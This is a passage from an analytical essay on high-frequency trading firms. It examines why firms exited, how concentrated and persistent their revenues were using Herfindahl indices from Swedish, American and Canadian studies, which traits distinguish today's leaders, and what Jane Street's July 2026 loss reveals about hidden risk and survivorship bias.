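Several of the takeovers came in 2017, when US stock prices were unusually calm, which may explain their timing better than cost and speed do. Baron and colleagues found that specialist takers earned more in the futures market when prices were more volatile. They estimated that halving volatility would have cut the average taker's daily profit, which started at $68,100 in 2010, by about $30,000. Mixed firms did better in calm markets, so low volatility would not have hurt every firm. The estimates cover one contract from 2010 to 2012, so they can only suggest what happened to firms in 2017.

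The loss of some HFT firms could also reduce the income of others. In August 2010, about 44% of the takers' gains, measured one minute after each trade, came at the expense of other HFT firms. A taker that bought a rival that posted quotes therefore removed one of its own sources of profit. A wave of exits could continue after the original pressure had eased, as predators decline after their prey. No one seems to have tested whether this happened among trading firms.

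### How many failed suddenly

The public record is too incomplete to show how many firms disappeared for each reason, but it is enough to roughly classify Knight and the six firms that CAIA named.

| Cause | Firms |
|---|---|
| Sudden failure | Knight |
| Falling revenue and rising costs, documented in accounts | Getco |
| Change of business, not a death | Teza |
| Cause not established | Chopper, Infinium, RGM, Sun Trading |

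Only one of the seven clearly collapsed because of a sudden failure. The four unexplained cases were probably mostly slow declines, as MacKenzie's explanation suggests, but without accounts for those firms this remains an inference. Some of their owners may also have sold for personal reasons, such as wanting to retire.

Even one in seven may overstate how common sudden failures are. Knight was a listed company with customers, and its orders moved the prices of dozens of stocks, so a regulator investigated and published the details. A private firm that earned a little less each year and then sold its servers would leave far less evidence. The figure could also be too low if a private firm hid a large loss and quickly found a buyer.

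Whether a firm survives a sudden loss also depends on how much money it has. Jane Street's loss in July 2026 was more than thirty times as large as Knight's, but Jane Street remained one of the largest trading firms.

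## Concentration and persistence of revenue

Takeovers reduced the number of trading firms, but the number of firms in a market is a poor guide to how they divide the revenue. If a tiny lead in speed decides who wins each race, one might expect the same few firms to earn most of the money month after month. Baron and colleagues found in their Swedish and American records that revenue was concentrated and that firms' results persisted, but neither finding proves that the market is winner-take-all.

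### The Herfindahl index

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

*H* = Σ *s*².

If four firms have a quarter of the market each, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one firm has 70% and three have 10% each, it is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. Squaring gives large firms most of the weight, so the index rises as the largest firm takes share from the others. Its maximum is 1, when one firm has the whole market, and its minimum is 1/*N*, when *N* firms have equal shares.

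Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value. For the market with one large firm and three small ones, that number is 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

### Swedish stocks

Baron and colleagues calculated the index for each trading day and averaged it over half-years, once using shares of trading volume and once using shares of revenue. In the table below, the number of active firms is the total daily revenue divided by the average per firm, and the last column is 1 divided by the revenue index.

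| Half-year | Active firms a day | Index by volume | Index by revenue | Equal firms, by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, first | 8.5 | 0.292 | 0.351 | 2.8 |
| 2010, second | 8.0 | 0.304 | 0.354 | 2.8 |
| 2011, first | 11.9 | 0.282 | 0.327 | 3.1 |
| 2011, second | 10.3 | 0.225 | 0.275 | 3.6 |
| 2012, first | 12.2 | 0.199 | 0.282 | 3.5 |
| 2012, second | 12.5 | 0.216 | 0.306 | 3.3 |
| 2013, first | 12.3 | 0.206 | 0.334 | 3.0 |
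| 2013, second | 12.7 | 0.186 | 0.298 | 3.4 |
| 2014, first | 10.6 | 0.269 | 0.328 | 3.0 |
| 2014, second | 11.4 | 0.290 | 0.344 | 2.9 |

About eleven HFT firms traded these stocks on a typical day, but revenue was about as concentrated as if three firms had shared it equally. The number of active firms rose by half between 2010 and 2013, yet revenue became hardly less concentrated. A straight line fitted to the daily values of revenue concentration showed no significant trend.

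They found that concentration by volume fell by 0.009 a year, which they considered too small to matter. But a straight line fits the volume figures badly. The concentration index fell by more than a third between 2010 and late 2013, from the equivalent of about three equal firms to more than five, and then returned almost to its starting level.

For comparison, Baron and colleagues cite a 2005 study of NASDAQ market makers by Van Ness, Van Ness and Warr, in which the volume index averaged 0.14 and ranged from 0.037 to 0.439. The Swedish volume figures are all above that average but well within the range. Market making could be just as concentrated in some stocks when people set many of the quotes.

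### American index futures

Baron and colleagues calculated separate profit and volume indices for each type of firm trading the E-mini contract. Among specialist takers, the profit index was 0.362 in 2010 and the volume index was 0.200, and neither showed a clear trend over the next two years. Among specialist market makers, both indices rose steadily.

| Specialist market makers | 2010 | Second half of 2012 |
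|---|---|---|
| Index by profit | 0.287 | 0.545 |
| Equal firms, by profit | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Index by volume | 0.129 | 0.331 |
| Equal firms, by volume | 7.8 | 3.0 |

This is the largest change in concentration in either study, but the periods are short. The records run from August 2010 to August 2012, and the economists left out March, June, September and December, when traders move from an expiring contract to the next one. So "2010" covers three months, and "the second half of 2012" covers July and August. Each "firm" is again one trading account.

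The market makers were also the least profitable group. Over the two years they together averaged about $107,000 a day, compared with $396,000 for the specialist takers and $525,000 for the mixed firms. In February 2011 the market makers lost money as a group. When total profit is close to zero, one account that has a good day can earn most of the gains, which makes the profit index jump.

The volume index, which does not have this weakness, rose even faster. The group's total volume stayed roughly constant, so a few accounts must have taken over trading that many accounts used to do. Market making therefore probably did become more concentrated, at least for this contract.

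The rise in concentration among market makers had little effect on the concentration of HFT profits as a whole. The combined index is the sum of each group's index multiplied by the square of that group's share of profits. Market makers earned about 10.4% of HFT profits in the contract, so they contributed about 0.104² × 0.287 = 0.003 to the combined index in 2010. By 2012 they would have contributed 0.006.

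### How much concentration luck would produce

Baron and colleagues interpreted the American results as a sign of a winner-take-all industry. Judging that interpretation requires knowing what the index would be if all firms were equally good.

It would not be 1/*N*, because equally good firms have different luck. Suppose that each firm's gain for the day follows an exponential distribution, in which small gains are common and large ones rare. The average index is then

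2 / (*N* + 1).

With eight firms this is 0.22, nearly twice the value for eight equal shares.

| Firms with gains that day | Index if shares are equal | Average index with equal skill and random gains |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The exponential distribution is only an assumption. Luck would produce a lower index if gains varied less from firm to firm, and a higher one if enormous gains were more common.

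The economists included only firms that did not lose money, because a negative market share makes no sense, so the table's row for all active firms is the wrong one to use. Many firms probably lost money on any given day. The median Swedish firm had an annual Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 1.61, or about 0.10 per day. If its daily results followed a bell curve, it would have lost money on about 46% of days. On the same assumption, even a firm with a ratio of 11, higher than about 90% of the others, would have lost money on about a quarter of days.

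If 40% of the eleven active firms lost money on a typical day, the revenue concentration index would cover only the other six or seven. Luck alone would then produce an index of 0.25 to 0.29. The actual index averaged 0.32, so luck could account for most of the measured concentration.

Calculating the index daily also inflates it. Suppose one of two firms in a market earns all the revenue on Monday and the other earns the same amount on Tuesday. The index is 1 on each day but 0.5 over the two days together. Over longer periods, good and bad luck partly cancel, but the effect of a lasting advantage remains.

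The Swedish study provides enough information for a rough index over a longer period. If *N* firms have an average revenue of *μ* with a standard deviation of *σ* between them, the index is

(1 + (*σ*/*μ*)²) / *N*.

The 16 firms' long-run average revenues had a mean of 18,181 kronor a day and a standard deviation of 29,519, which gives a Herfindahl index of about 0.23, equivalent to 4.4 equal firms. This includes the firms that lost money on average, at least a quarter of the total, and excluding them would lower the index further. But the calculation weights a firm that traded for a few months the same as one that traded for five years, which may understate the concentration of total earnings. Even so, the daily figures of 0.275 to 0.354 probably exaggerate how unequal the firms were in the long run.

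The firms' earnings were still very unequal. The median firm earned about 7,000 kronor a day, while a firm at the 90th percentile earned about 61,000. Trading volume, which depends much less on luck than profit does, was unequal too. Its concentration index averaged 0.25, compared with the 0.09 that eleven firms with equal volumes would have had.

### Why the index cannot identify a winner-take-all market

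Even a perfectly measured index would not settle the question, because the index can change with the firms' chances of winning while the rules of the race stay the same. In the earlier model of the race for stale quotes, every race is winner-take-all. If five equally fast firms each win a fifth of the races, the index over a day is 0.20, the lowest possible value for five firms. If one firm wins 60% of the races and the other four win 10% each, the index is 0.40.

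An industry without races can also have a high concentration index. If data and equipment cost so much that only three firms can afford them, the index will be at least 0.33, even if a slightly slower firm loses only slightly more business. The Swedish figures fit this explanation about as well as they fit a contest over speed.

Baron and colleagues were more cautious in the Swedish study, noting that high concentration need not mean a lack of competition. They treated high concentration, persistent results and difficult entry as predictions of a theory in which how firms rank by speed matters. The link between speed rank and revenue is more direct evidence for that theory than the Herfindahl index of concentration.

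### Whether the same firms stay ahead

If luck alone explained why some firms earn more than others, the leaders in one period would be no more likely than other firms to lead in the next. Baron and colleagues tested this by using each firm's result in one period to predict its result in the next. They first converted each result to standard deviations from that period's average, so that a good period for the whole industry would not look like persistent success. The estimated coefficient is close to 1 if firms keep their positions and 0 if past results have no predictive value.

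| Measure of performance | Day to day | Month to month | Month to month, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.235 | 0.631 | 0.464 |
| Return on capital | 0.387 | 0.446 | 0.539 |
| Sharpe ratio | not measured | 0.763 | 0.196 |
| Revenue per krona traded | 0.023 (could be chance) | 0.106 (could be chance) | 0.134 |

A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average in one month was typically 0.63 standard deviations above average in the next, which is strong evidence that differences in revenue were not pure luck. By contrast, past performance generally does not predict future performance among actively managed mutual funds, according to research the economists cite.

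The Sharpe ratio has the highest monthly coefficient, 0.763, but this may be misleading. When the economists used only the firms' ranks, the coefficient fell to 0.196, and these ranks were less stable than revenue ranks. A few firms probably kept exceptionally high ratios, which dominate the first calculation, while the order of the other firms changed a good deal from month to month.

Baron and colleagues also found persistence in the American futures market. The monthly coefficient for returns was 0.723 for specialist takers, 0.725 for specialist market makers and 0.407 for mixed firms. This test did not put firms' results on a common scale, but when the economists did so, all three types still showed persistence from one day to the next. The American market was larger and had different rules and more firms, so the result does not depend on a few unusual companies in Stockholm.

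### Why months are more predictable than days

The Swedish revenue coefficient is much higher from month to month than from day to day. If a firm's lead simply faded, with 23.5% of it remaining after each day, almost nothing would be left after a week, and the monthly coefficient would be close to zero.

A better explanation is that firms differ in some lasting way, and that daily luck hides much of the difference. Suppose that every firm has a fixed level of ability and that the rest of each day's result is independent luck. A daily coefficient of 0.235 would mean that ability accounts for 23.5% of the variation between firms on a given day. Averaging over 21 trading days leaves ability unchanged and cancels most of the luck, so the monthly coefficient should be

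21 × 0.235 / (1 + 20 × 0.235) ≈ 0.87.

The actual coefficient was 0.631. One possible reason is that some firms improved or fell behind within a few months. But the daily estimate is imprecise. Its rough 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.41, and a true value near the bottom would imply a monthly coefficient of about 0.6. The data therefore support lasting differences between firms but do not establish how long they last.

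### What persistence cannot show

Persistently high revenue does not show why a firm does well, because speed, good forecasts, cheap borrowing or skilled staff could each give it a lead that lasts for months.

Persistent revenue could also come from size alone. A firm that trades ten times as much as its rivals, with the same profit on each trade, will earn more every month. This seems to describe the Swedish firms quite well, because their revenue persisted while their revenue per krona traded hardly did. Large volume may itself result from skill, since a slow firm would struggle to catch so many opportunities. But the coefficient does not distinguish firms that are large because they are good from those that are large because their owners supplied more money.

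Firms that stay at the bottom raise the persistence coefficient just as much as firms that stay at the top. In Sweden, a firm at the 10th percentile lost about 7,600 kronor a day on average. Some of the losing firms may have been making up their losses in futures or foreign stocks that the data do not cover.

Firms that leave the market affect the results in another way, because the calculation requires results from two successive periods. If a firm performs well and then suddenly stops trading, it has no later result, so the calculation doesn't count its exit as a decline in performance.

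A monthly coefficient of 0.631 indicates enough persistence for successful firms to build up capital for a while, so selection can operate. It does not show that the trait behind their success will still be valuable in five years.

### Did competition reduce total revenue?

Competition did not reduce the firms' combined revenue in Sweden. Between early 2010 and late 2014, HFT volume in the 25 stocks tripled, from 1.6 billion to 4.9 billion kronor a day, while revenue per million kronor traded fell from about 100 kronor to 44. Total revenue was about 166,000 kronor a day at the start and 193,000 at the end, after reaching nearly 350,000 in early 2011 and again in early 2014. Baron and colleagues found no significant trend in revenue per firm.

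The economists suggest that the firms may have traded more and more in pursuit of the same number of opportunities. This fits the race model, in which faster trading does not increase the total prize.

In the American contract, total profits varied too much for a simple comparison. The specialist takers earned $2.7 million a day in August 2011, a turbulent month, and lost $86,000 a day in January 2012. After adjusting for volatility and other traders' volume, Baron and colleagues found no general decline in HFT profits.

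These markets were a small part of the industry. The Swedish total averaged about 258,000 kronor a day, or roughly $9 million a year, less than 2% of the trading revenue that Virtu alone reported for 2013. *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012), an earlier draft of the American study, reports that all HFT firms together earned over $23 million in the E-mini in August 2010. The studies measure concentration within particular markets, so a firm that leads in one of them may be small in the industry as a whole.

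### The leading firms in 2025 and 2026

The leading trading firms now earn far more than any HFT firm reported around 2012. The figures below are for net trading revenue, which usually means trading gains minus some direct costs, such as exchange fees.

| Firm | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | $16.1 billion in the first quarter |
| Hudson River Trading | roughly $12 billion to $21 billion (estimate) | more than $21 billion in nine months |
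| Citadel Securities | less than in the first nine months of 2026 | more than $15 billion in nine months |

The Citadel Securities figure comes from a Chinese-language newspaper article, 星島日報's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026), which reports that the company beat its 2025 full-year record in nine months. For Hudson River Trading, Davies (2026), in *Morning Coffee*, reports growth of 74% in the first nine months and links to a Bloomberg article whose web address gives a total of more than $21 billion, also above the full-year record. Dividing 21 by 1.74 gives about $12 billion for the first nine months of 2025. The company's revenue for all of 2025 was therefore probably at least $12 billion, and it cannot have exceeded the nine-month total for 2026.

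These limits allow a rough comparison. Even if both competitors' 2025 revenues were close to their totals for nine months of 2026, Jane Street would have earned slightly more than half of the three firms' combined revenue. A Herfindahl index for the three would mean little, because it would leave out every other firm and even three equal firms would have an index of 0.33.

The London quantitative fund Quadrature, which is not an HFT firm, made $8.7 billion in trading profits in one year, according to Hedgeweek's *London quant fund Quadrature generates $8.7bn in trading profits*. That profit is about nine times the revenue Getco reported in 2009, Getco's best year on record.

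Revenue can change sharply from one quarter to the next. Hudson River Trading earned a record $11.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *Hudson River Trading第二季度交易收入达到创纪录的114亿美元* (2026), a short report on a Chinese financial news site. That was more than half of its total for the nine months. Citadel Securities earned $3.4 billion in the third quarter, 29% more than a year earlier but well below its average of nearly $6 billion over the previous two quarters. Jane Street's loss in July 2026 was almost as large as its entire first-quarter revenue.

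Market conditions probably explain part of the growth. Davies attributes the good results to a choppy market without a strong overall direction, in which market makers tend to buy when prices dip and sell when they recover. Firms do badly when little happens, and also when prices move far in one direction and leave them with losing positions. When several trading firms have a record year together, it is hard to tell from their revenues which is best, so Baron and colleagues removed the industry average before testing for persistence.

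### Whether the leaders of 2012 still lead

Most of the firms operating in 2012 were private and published no accounts, so they cannot all be ranked. Among those whose figures Baron and colleagues collected, Getco was the largest in 2011, at twice the size of Virtu, but that lead disappeared within a year. Jump Trading earned $512 million in 2010, and the Dutch firm Flow Traders earned €125 million in 2012.

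Virtu later absorbed Getco's business and was still reporting to its own shareholders in July 2026, when it published *Virtu Announces Second Quarter 2026 Results*. But none of Virtu, Jump and Flow Traders is in the "Big Three" that McMurray names. Hudson River Trading's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost 20 times Virtu's for all of 2012. So the leaders have changed, at least among the firms with public accounts from that time.

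The three companies now at the top were all active by 2010, so the change at the top came mainly from the growth of established firms. Some of them may already have been earning more than Getco or Virtu in 2012 without publishing their figures.

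## Traits other than speed among the firms that grew

Faster firms tended to earn more revenue than slower ones in Stockholm between 2010 and 2014, but Getco's revenue fell despite its spending on speed, while its technology costs rose. Jane Street, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading have since become the largest trading firms. They differ from many of the firms that disappeared in several ways, including how many markets they trade in, how much capital they have and how long they hold positions.

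To show that one of these traits caused growth, a researcher would need evidence that firms with the trait grew more than similar firms without it, and that they had the trait before they grew. Public information rarely settles either point. Comparing one firm that grew with one that did not can show that a trait doesn't guarantee success, but it can't prove that the trait helped.

### How many strategies coexist

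A trait that helps with one kind of trading may be useless for another, so the number of kinds matters. Boehmer, Li and Saar (2017) studied this in *The Competitive Landscape of High-Frequency Trading Firms*, using Canadian regulatory records that identify each firm on every trading venue in the country. They found 31 HFT firms trading 52 large stocks on 30 days between June 2010 and March 2011.

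The firms keep their methods secret, so the economists compared their behaviour. For each stock and each second, they counted the messages each firm sent, including new offers, cancellations and orders that traded immediately. If two firms' counts rise and fall together in the same stocks, the firms are probably reacting to the same events. The economists then applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds a few patterns that explain as much of the variation in a large dataset as possible.

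The economists found three trading patterns, each shared by several firms. Eight firms followed one that looked like arbitrage between exchanges, six followed one that looked like market making, and four followed one that looked like short-term bets on the direction of prices. Four of these firms followed two patterns, so 14 firms followed at least one, and the other 17 did not clearly follow any. The economists inferred the labels from the market conditions in which each pattern was most active, and they stress that the labels are tentative.

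The 14 firms with common strategies sent 96% of all HFT messages and accounted for 79% of HFT trading volume. But the three patterns together explained only about 20% of the variation in the firms' activity, so even firms in the same group did many things differently. A firm also needed a correlation of only 0.35 with a pattern to be placed in its group.

These shares imply that the average firm with a common strategy traded about four and a half times as much as the average firm with an unusual one. This may be surprising, since a firm with an unusual strategy has fewer direct rivals. Most niches may contain little money, or growing firms may add strategies that others already use. Ten months of data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

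*The diversity of high-frequency traders* (Hagströmer and Nordén, 2013) divides the HFT firms on the Stockholm exchange into market makers and "opportunistic" firms, which relied on arbitrage and on following price trends. Market makers did 63–72% of HFT volume and were faster. They also held smaller positions, according to Finextra's summary of the research, *Highly frequent volatility*. Opportunistic firms did the remaining 28–37% with slower systems and larger positions, on the same exchange where speed rank predicted revenue. Some of them may have been losing money, since volume doesn't measure profit. Still, both studies suggest that several ways of competing can coexist, at least for a while.

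### Breadth across markets

Jane Street started in 2000 by trading American depositary receipts, which are US-listed certificates for shares in foreign companies. It expanded into exchange-traded funds and then into many kinds of assets around the world, according to 金融界's *华尔街顶级做市商为何踩中AI投资巨雷？* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial website. Breadth gives a firm more opportunities and makes it less likely to lose money on all its trades on the same day. It also exposes the firm to more regulators, and India's regulator has brought a case against Jane Street.

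Getco traded in many markets too, so breadth does not guarantee growth, or even protect a firm from a steep decline.

Boehmer and colleagues found that in Canada, the HFT firms with the largest market shares were more often active on the main exchange and another venue within the same hundredth of a second. But a large firm can afford more connections and staff, so its size may explain its breadth. At Jane Street, size and breadth seem to have developed together. The firm succeeded in a narrow business, used the proceeds to enter another, and grew further.

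### Capital and borrowing

Capital affects whether a firm survives a bad month. Knight Capital lost about $460 million in August 2012, roughly a third of its 2011 revenue of about $1.4 billion. Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026, or 38% of its 2025 revenue. The two losses were similar relative to revenue, but Knight had to give up most of the company to outside investors within days, while Jane Street kept trading and sold billions of dollars of bonds the following month.

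It is less clear whether having more capital makes a firm grow. A firm that sells nearly everything it buys within minutes needs little money for each trade, and extra money will not help it reach a stale quote sooner. In Farmer's model of trading strategies, putting more capital into a strategy eventually reduces its profit.

Much of Jane Street's capital probably came from earlier profits. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month in a decade* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) quotes an internal note in which Turner Batty, a partner at the firm, mentioned a "large year-to-date increase in trading capital". The firm also borrows heavily, and the August bonds were meant to replace older loans and pay for technology and new trading strategies. Lenders are more willing to finance a firm that is already profitable, so borrowing, like retained profit, tends to follow success.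 Both can then support further growth, but mainly in trades that tie up money for longer.

### Longer holding periods

Jane Street told investors in its debt documents that its strategies had begun to include long-term bets like those of a hedge fund, according to 金融界. It also invested directly in the AI company Anthropic and in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power.

Teza also moved to longer holding periods, but it is not among today's largest trading firms. It made the change to leave high-frequency trading, whereas Jane Street kept its short-term business and added longer holding periods to it.

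Jane Street's longer bets seem to have followed its growth. The firm had been a successful market maker for years before they became important, and it probably turned to them because it earned more than it could usefully reinvest in short-term trading. Doherty and colleagues note that Jane Street's record revenue in 2025 included gains on long-term investments. A ranking by revenue therefore reflects how much a firm has invested and how well those investments have done, as well as how well it trades.

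### Paid access to retail orders

Many American brokers that serve small investors send their customers' orders to a trading firm instead of an exchange, and the firm often pays the brokers for those orders. Small investors rarely know where a price will be a second later, so a market maker that trades with them is less likely to lose money on an outdated quote.

In the earlier market-making example, a firm earned an average of 1 − 5*p* dollars per round, where *p* was the share of rounds that ended badly. If *p* is 10% on an exchange and 2% for retail orders, the firm averages 50 cents a round on the exchange and 90 cents on retail orders. It can therefore pay a broker up to 40 cents for each retail order and still earn at least as much as on the exchange.

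Citadel Securities grew into one of the largest trading firms with a big retail business. Knight and Automated Trading Desk were also among the main buyers of retail orders, but both ended up under other owners. Citigroup sold Automated Trading Desk's assets to Citadel Securities in 2016. Knight's software failure shows that a firm can have good access to retail orders and still lose its independence, but it is not evidence that those orders are unprofitable.

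Access to retail orders may also depend on size. A broker wants a firm that can handle orders in thousands of stocks at any time of the trading day, which a small newcomer usually cannot do. Retail orders are therefore more likely to help a firm that is already fairly large than to explain how it became large.

### Research and computing

XTX Markets, one of the few newcomers that grew large, now has more than 25,000 GPUs. Getco also spent heavily on technology, but it shrank.

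XTX uses most of its computers to find better forecasts, while much of Getco's spending went on data and connections that its rivals could also buy. Any firm with enough money can buy GPUs too, so XTX's advantage would have to come from what its researchers do with them.

The timing also makes it hard to credit computing power for XTX's growth. MacKenzie already counted XTX among the large firms in March 2019, and the figure of 20,000 GPUs dates from 2024. Its present computers therefore cannot have caused its early growth, though it may have had unusually high computing power for its size from the start.

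### Tight position limits

In 2012, Virtu's software enforced its position limits, while Knight's software did not enforce the limit that Knight exceeded. Virtu later bought the company that Knight had become part of. This is probably the clearest case in which two firms differed in a trait before their fortunes diverged, but it rests on one accident at one firm.

Studies of HFT firms are poorly suited to testing whether tight position limits help firms grow, because researchers often include only firms that hold small positions. If looser limits made some firms grow faster, the studies would miss those firms.

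The Canadian economists instead selected firms by measuring how often a firm's position crossed its end-of-day level during the day. A firm that alternates quickly between buying and selling crosses that level often, while one that slowly builds up a large position rarely does. The middle figure for trades in the table below is derived from the overall average.

| Share of all Canadian trading | Firms | Trades a day, per firm | Crossings a day, per firm |
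|---|---|---|---|
| Over 4% | 4 | 102,035 | 73.0 |
| 1% to 4% | 6 | about 23,700 | 13.4 |
| Under 1% | 21 | 2,489 | 4.3 |

The largest firms crossed that level 17 times as often as the smallest but traded 41 times as much, so they crossed it less often relative to their trading. The figures therefore give no clear sign that the largest firms kept their positions tighter.

### Secrecy and ownership by partners

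All of these firms keep their trading methods secret, and something that nearly every firm does cannot explain why only some of them grew.

Firms differ in how much they reveal about their finances. Jane Street's refinancing in August 2026 cost $200 million, plus another $200 million a year, but freed it from publishing its profits and losses, according to eFinancialCareers' *What a Jane Street partner said about losing $15bn in July alone*. The annual cost is about half a percent of its 2025 revenue. Jane Street can pay that much for privacy because it is already rich, so in this case secrecy looks more like a result of growth than a cause. Sun Trading was also private and published no accounts, but Hudson River Trading took it over in 2018.

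Jane Street's partners own the firm, and eFinancialCareers reports that it bases pay on the whole firm's performance instead of each trader's own profits. Both traits could help it grow. Traders paid this way have less reason to hide good ideas from colleagues, and partners can leave their profits in the business without satisfying outside shareholders.

KCG, by contrast, was a listed company, so Virtu could acquire it by offering its shareholders enough money. Ownership probably affected how long KCG stayed independent more than how well it traded, since Getco's revenue had already fallen steeply while it was privately owned. Firms can also grow without being partnerships, as Virtu did under the control of its founder's family.

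### Jane Street's loss in July 2026

Jane Street combined most of these traits, including breadth, capital, longer holding periods, heavy spending on computing and ownership by partners. In July 2026 it had its first month of negative trading revenue since 2016, according to 证券时报's *罕见爆仓，华尔街巨头巨亏1000亿，发生了什么？* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article. The loss is a good test of whether these traits made the firm strong or only made it look strong in favourable markets.

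Part of the loss came from a stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner founded to bet on AI-related companies. PPC Land's *Jane Street loses $15bn as leveraged AI bets collapse in July* notes that the investment was unusual for Jane Street, which normally trades its own capital. Situational Awareness had bought shares with borrowed money. When AI stocks fell in July, its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell most of its listed shares to Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund company. The fund lost 67% that month, according to Hedgeweek.

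Jane Street had invested $2.5 billion, and its stake had grown to $10 billion earlier in the year, according to a Wall Street Journal report that eFinancialCareers summarizes. A 67% fall would have reduced the stake to about $3.3 billion, a loss of $6.7 billion. This is consistent with the report's estimate of up to $7 billion and with Jane Street's statement that it was still ahead on the investment overall.

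Accounts of the rest of the loss differ. Sen (2026), in *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*, attributes the whole loss to the firm's exposure to the fund. The Wall Street Journal instead attributes the remaining $8 billion to Jane Street cutting its risk in other AI-related stocks, and Doherty and colleagues mention losing bets on Asian shares. Hedgeweek adds that these included shares outside the AI sector, many of which had been among the firm's best trades in the second quarter. Given the size of the stake, the fund alone probably accounts for less than half of the loss.

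Jane Street usually buys put options, which pay out when prices fall below a set level, to protect itself against sharp drops in the market. Hedgeweek reports that the options helped less than usual this time because AI stocks fell gradually over the month rather than all at once.

Jane Street's fast trading seems to have been unaffected. Batty wrote in his note that the firm had kept improving its short-term strategies and that this trading "seems more profitable than ever". He had a reason to reassure his colleagues, and outsiders cannot check the claim because Jane Street does not publish separate results for short-term and long-term trading. But it is plausible, because market makers often do well in volatile markets.

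Even after the July loss, Jane Street's revenue for the year was more than $40 billion by mid-August, already above its total for all of 2025. It must therefore have earned more than $55 billion in the rest of that period, and the loss was at most 27% of this.

Some of those earlier earnings had come from the same bets. Jane Street said the fall left its stake in the fund roughly flat for the year, so the stake had gained about as much in the first half of 2026 as it lost in July. If the firm counted those gains as trading revenue, nearly $7 billion of its strong first half was profit it never turned into cash. The same probably applies to some of the Asian shares. In an internal memo quoted in 华尔街见闻's *AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*, Jane Street said it had lost money largely on trades that had done very well in the second quarter.

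The loss therefore counts against the idea that longer holding periods made Jane Street a better firm, but it doesn't show that the firm was weak, because its short-term business and capital were enough to absorb the damage. Citadel gained because it had capital available at the right time. Its main fund was up only about 0.45% for July before the last week of the month but finished up 5.9%, mostly because it had bought the shares from Situational Awareness at a discount of roughly 10%, according to 证券时报.

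The loss is also weak evidence about the dangers of automated trading. Investing in Situational Awareness was a slow decision of the kind people make at these firms. None of the accounts explains how far software was involved in choosing the Asian shares.

### Whether competition favours hidden risk

A strategy can earn a little more than its rivals in most years and lose a great deal in a rare bad one. If firms using such a strategy grow faster before the bad year, competition may favour them even when the strategy is bad on average.

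Suppose that 200 firms start at the same size. Half are cautious and grow by 10% a year. The other half take more risk and grow by 15%, but each has a 5% chance every year of losing everything. The average growth factor for a risky firm is

0.95 × 1.15 ≈ 1.09,

slightly below the cautious firms' 1.10. Over time the risky firms as a group fall behind.

| After ten years | Cautious firms | Risky firms |
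|---|---|---|
| Still in business | 100 | about 60 |
| Size of each survivor (start = 1) | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Combined size of the group | 259 | 242 |

Yet the 60 largest firms in the industry are all risky. Someone who studied only these firms would wrongly conclude that taking risks is the better strategy. They would still make this mistake after 50 years, when only about eight risky firms would be left but each would be nine times as large as a cautious firm.

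In the example, selection removes risky firms one by one, but it also puts the risky firms that survive at the top. Which effect matters more depends on whether one measures the number of risky firms, the money they hold or how many of them are among the leaders. The example leaves out new firms, which would replace some of those that failed, and it assumes that firms fail independently. If one market crash could ruin many risky firms together, the industry might look safe for decades and then lose most of its leaders in a month.

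A long run of good results reveals little about this kind of risk. Jane Street went about ten years without a losing month. If a firm has a chance *q* of a losing month in any year, it goes ten years without one with probability (1 − *q*)¹⁰, which is still 5% when *q* is about 26%. Ten good years therefore make an annual risk much above one in four unlikely, but they do not rule out a risk of one in ten.

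These firms may restrain themselves better than the example suggests. Jane Street's partners have their own money at stake, whereas a trader at a large bank may earn a bonus in a good year and at worst lose a job in a bad one. The firm also adapted quickly, though only after the loss. Batty said that it had closed much of its risk in the areas where it lost money and reduced its risk elsewhere.

A trading firm's partners share its risk with its banks, which can lose money if the firm's positions fall in value faster than it can supply collateral. After July, the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England asked banks about their exposure to trading firms, including how it changes within a single day, according to Hedgeweek's *Fed and BoE tighten scrutiny of banks’ trading-firm exposures*. Banks often measure these exposures at the end of the day, so they could miss a position that a firm builds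 in the morning and closes in the afternoon. Lenders that cannot see the risk will probably charge too little for it, which gives risky firms a further advantage as long as nothing goes wrong.

Jane Street's loss is weak evidence that competition favours hidden risk. The longer bets added to the firm's revenue while markets rose, and the firm remained among the leaders after the loss. The bets may also have been good ones that lost money in a bad month. Deciding between these explanations would require the results of all the trading firms that made similar bets, including any that went out of business.

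### What studying survivors leaves out

Any attempt to explain success by listing what Jane Street, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading have in common is subject to survivorship bias, because it overlooks the firms that did not last. Chopper, Infinium and RGM may have had several of the same traits, but they left so little public information that this is difficult to check.

Even careful studies may miss firms that failed early. Baron and colleagues identified HFT firms in Sweden partly by their membership of a European lobby group that formed in June 2011, but the study's trading records begin in January 2010. A firm that quit in 2010 could not have joined the group, so it would be in the sample only if the researchers had found it through its website. If the study missed such firms, it would make the industry look more stable and more profitable than it was. The bias is probably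 small for the later years, when the group already existed.

This affects the Canadian data less because the regulator recorded every firm that traded, whether or not it lasted. The data include some less successful firms. An earlier draft of the study, *Correlated High-Frequency Trading* (Boehmer, Li and Saar, 2016), reports that some of the 31 firms had negative trading revenue before counting the rebates that exchanges pay for posted offers.

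A better test of the traits would start from a list like this one. The regulator knows the names of the 31 firms, so a researcher with access could record how each firm traded in 2010, how many markets it traded in and who owned it, and then find out what had happened to it by 2026. This test would use traits recorded before the outcomes and would include the firms that failed. With only 31 firms, it could detect only large differences, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried it.

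Public information about the largest firms may be getting worse. Jane Street's loss became public because the firm had to disclose it to prospective lenders during the refinancing. Jane Street no longer has to publish its results, so outsiders might not hear about another month like July 2026 unless the loss put the firm out of business.

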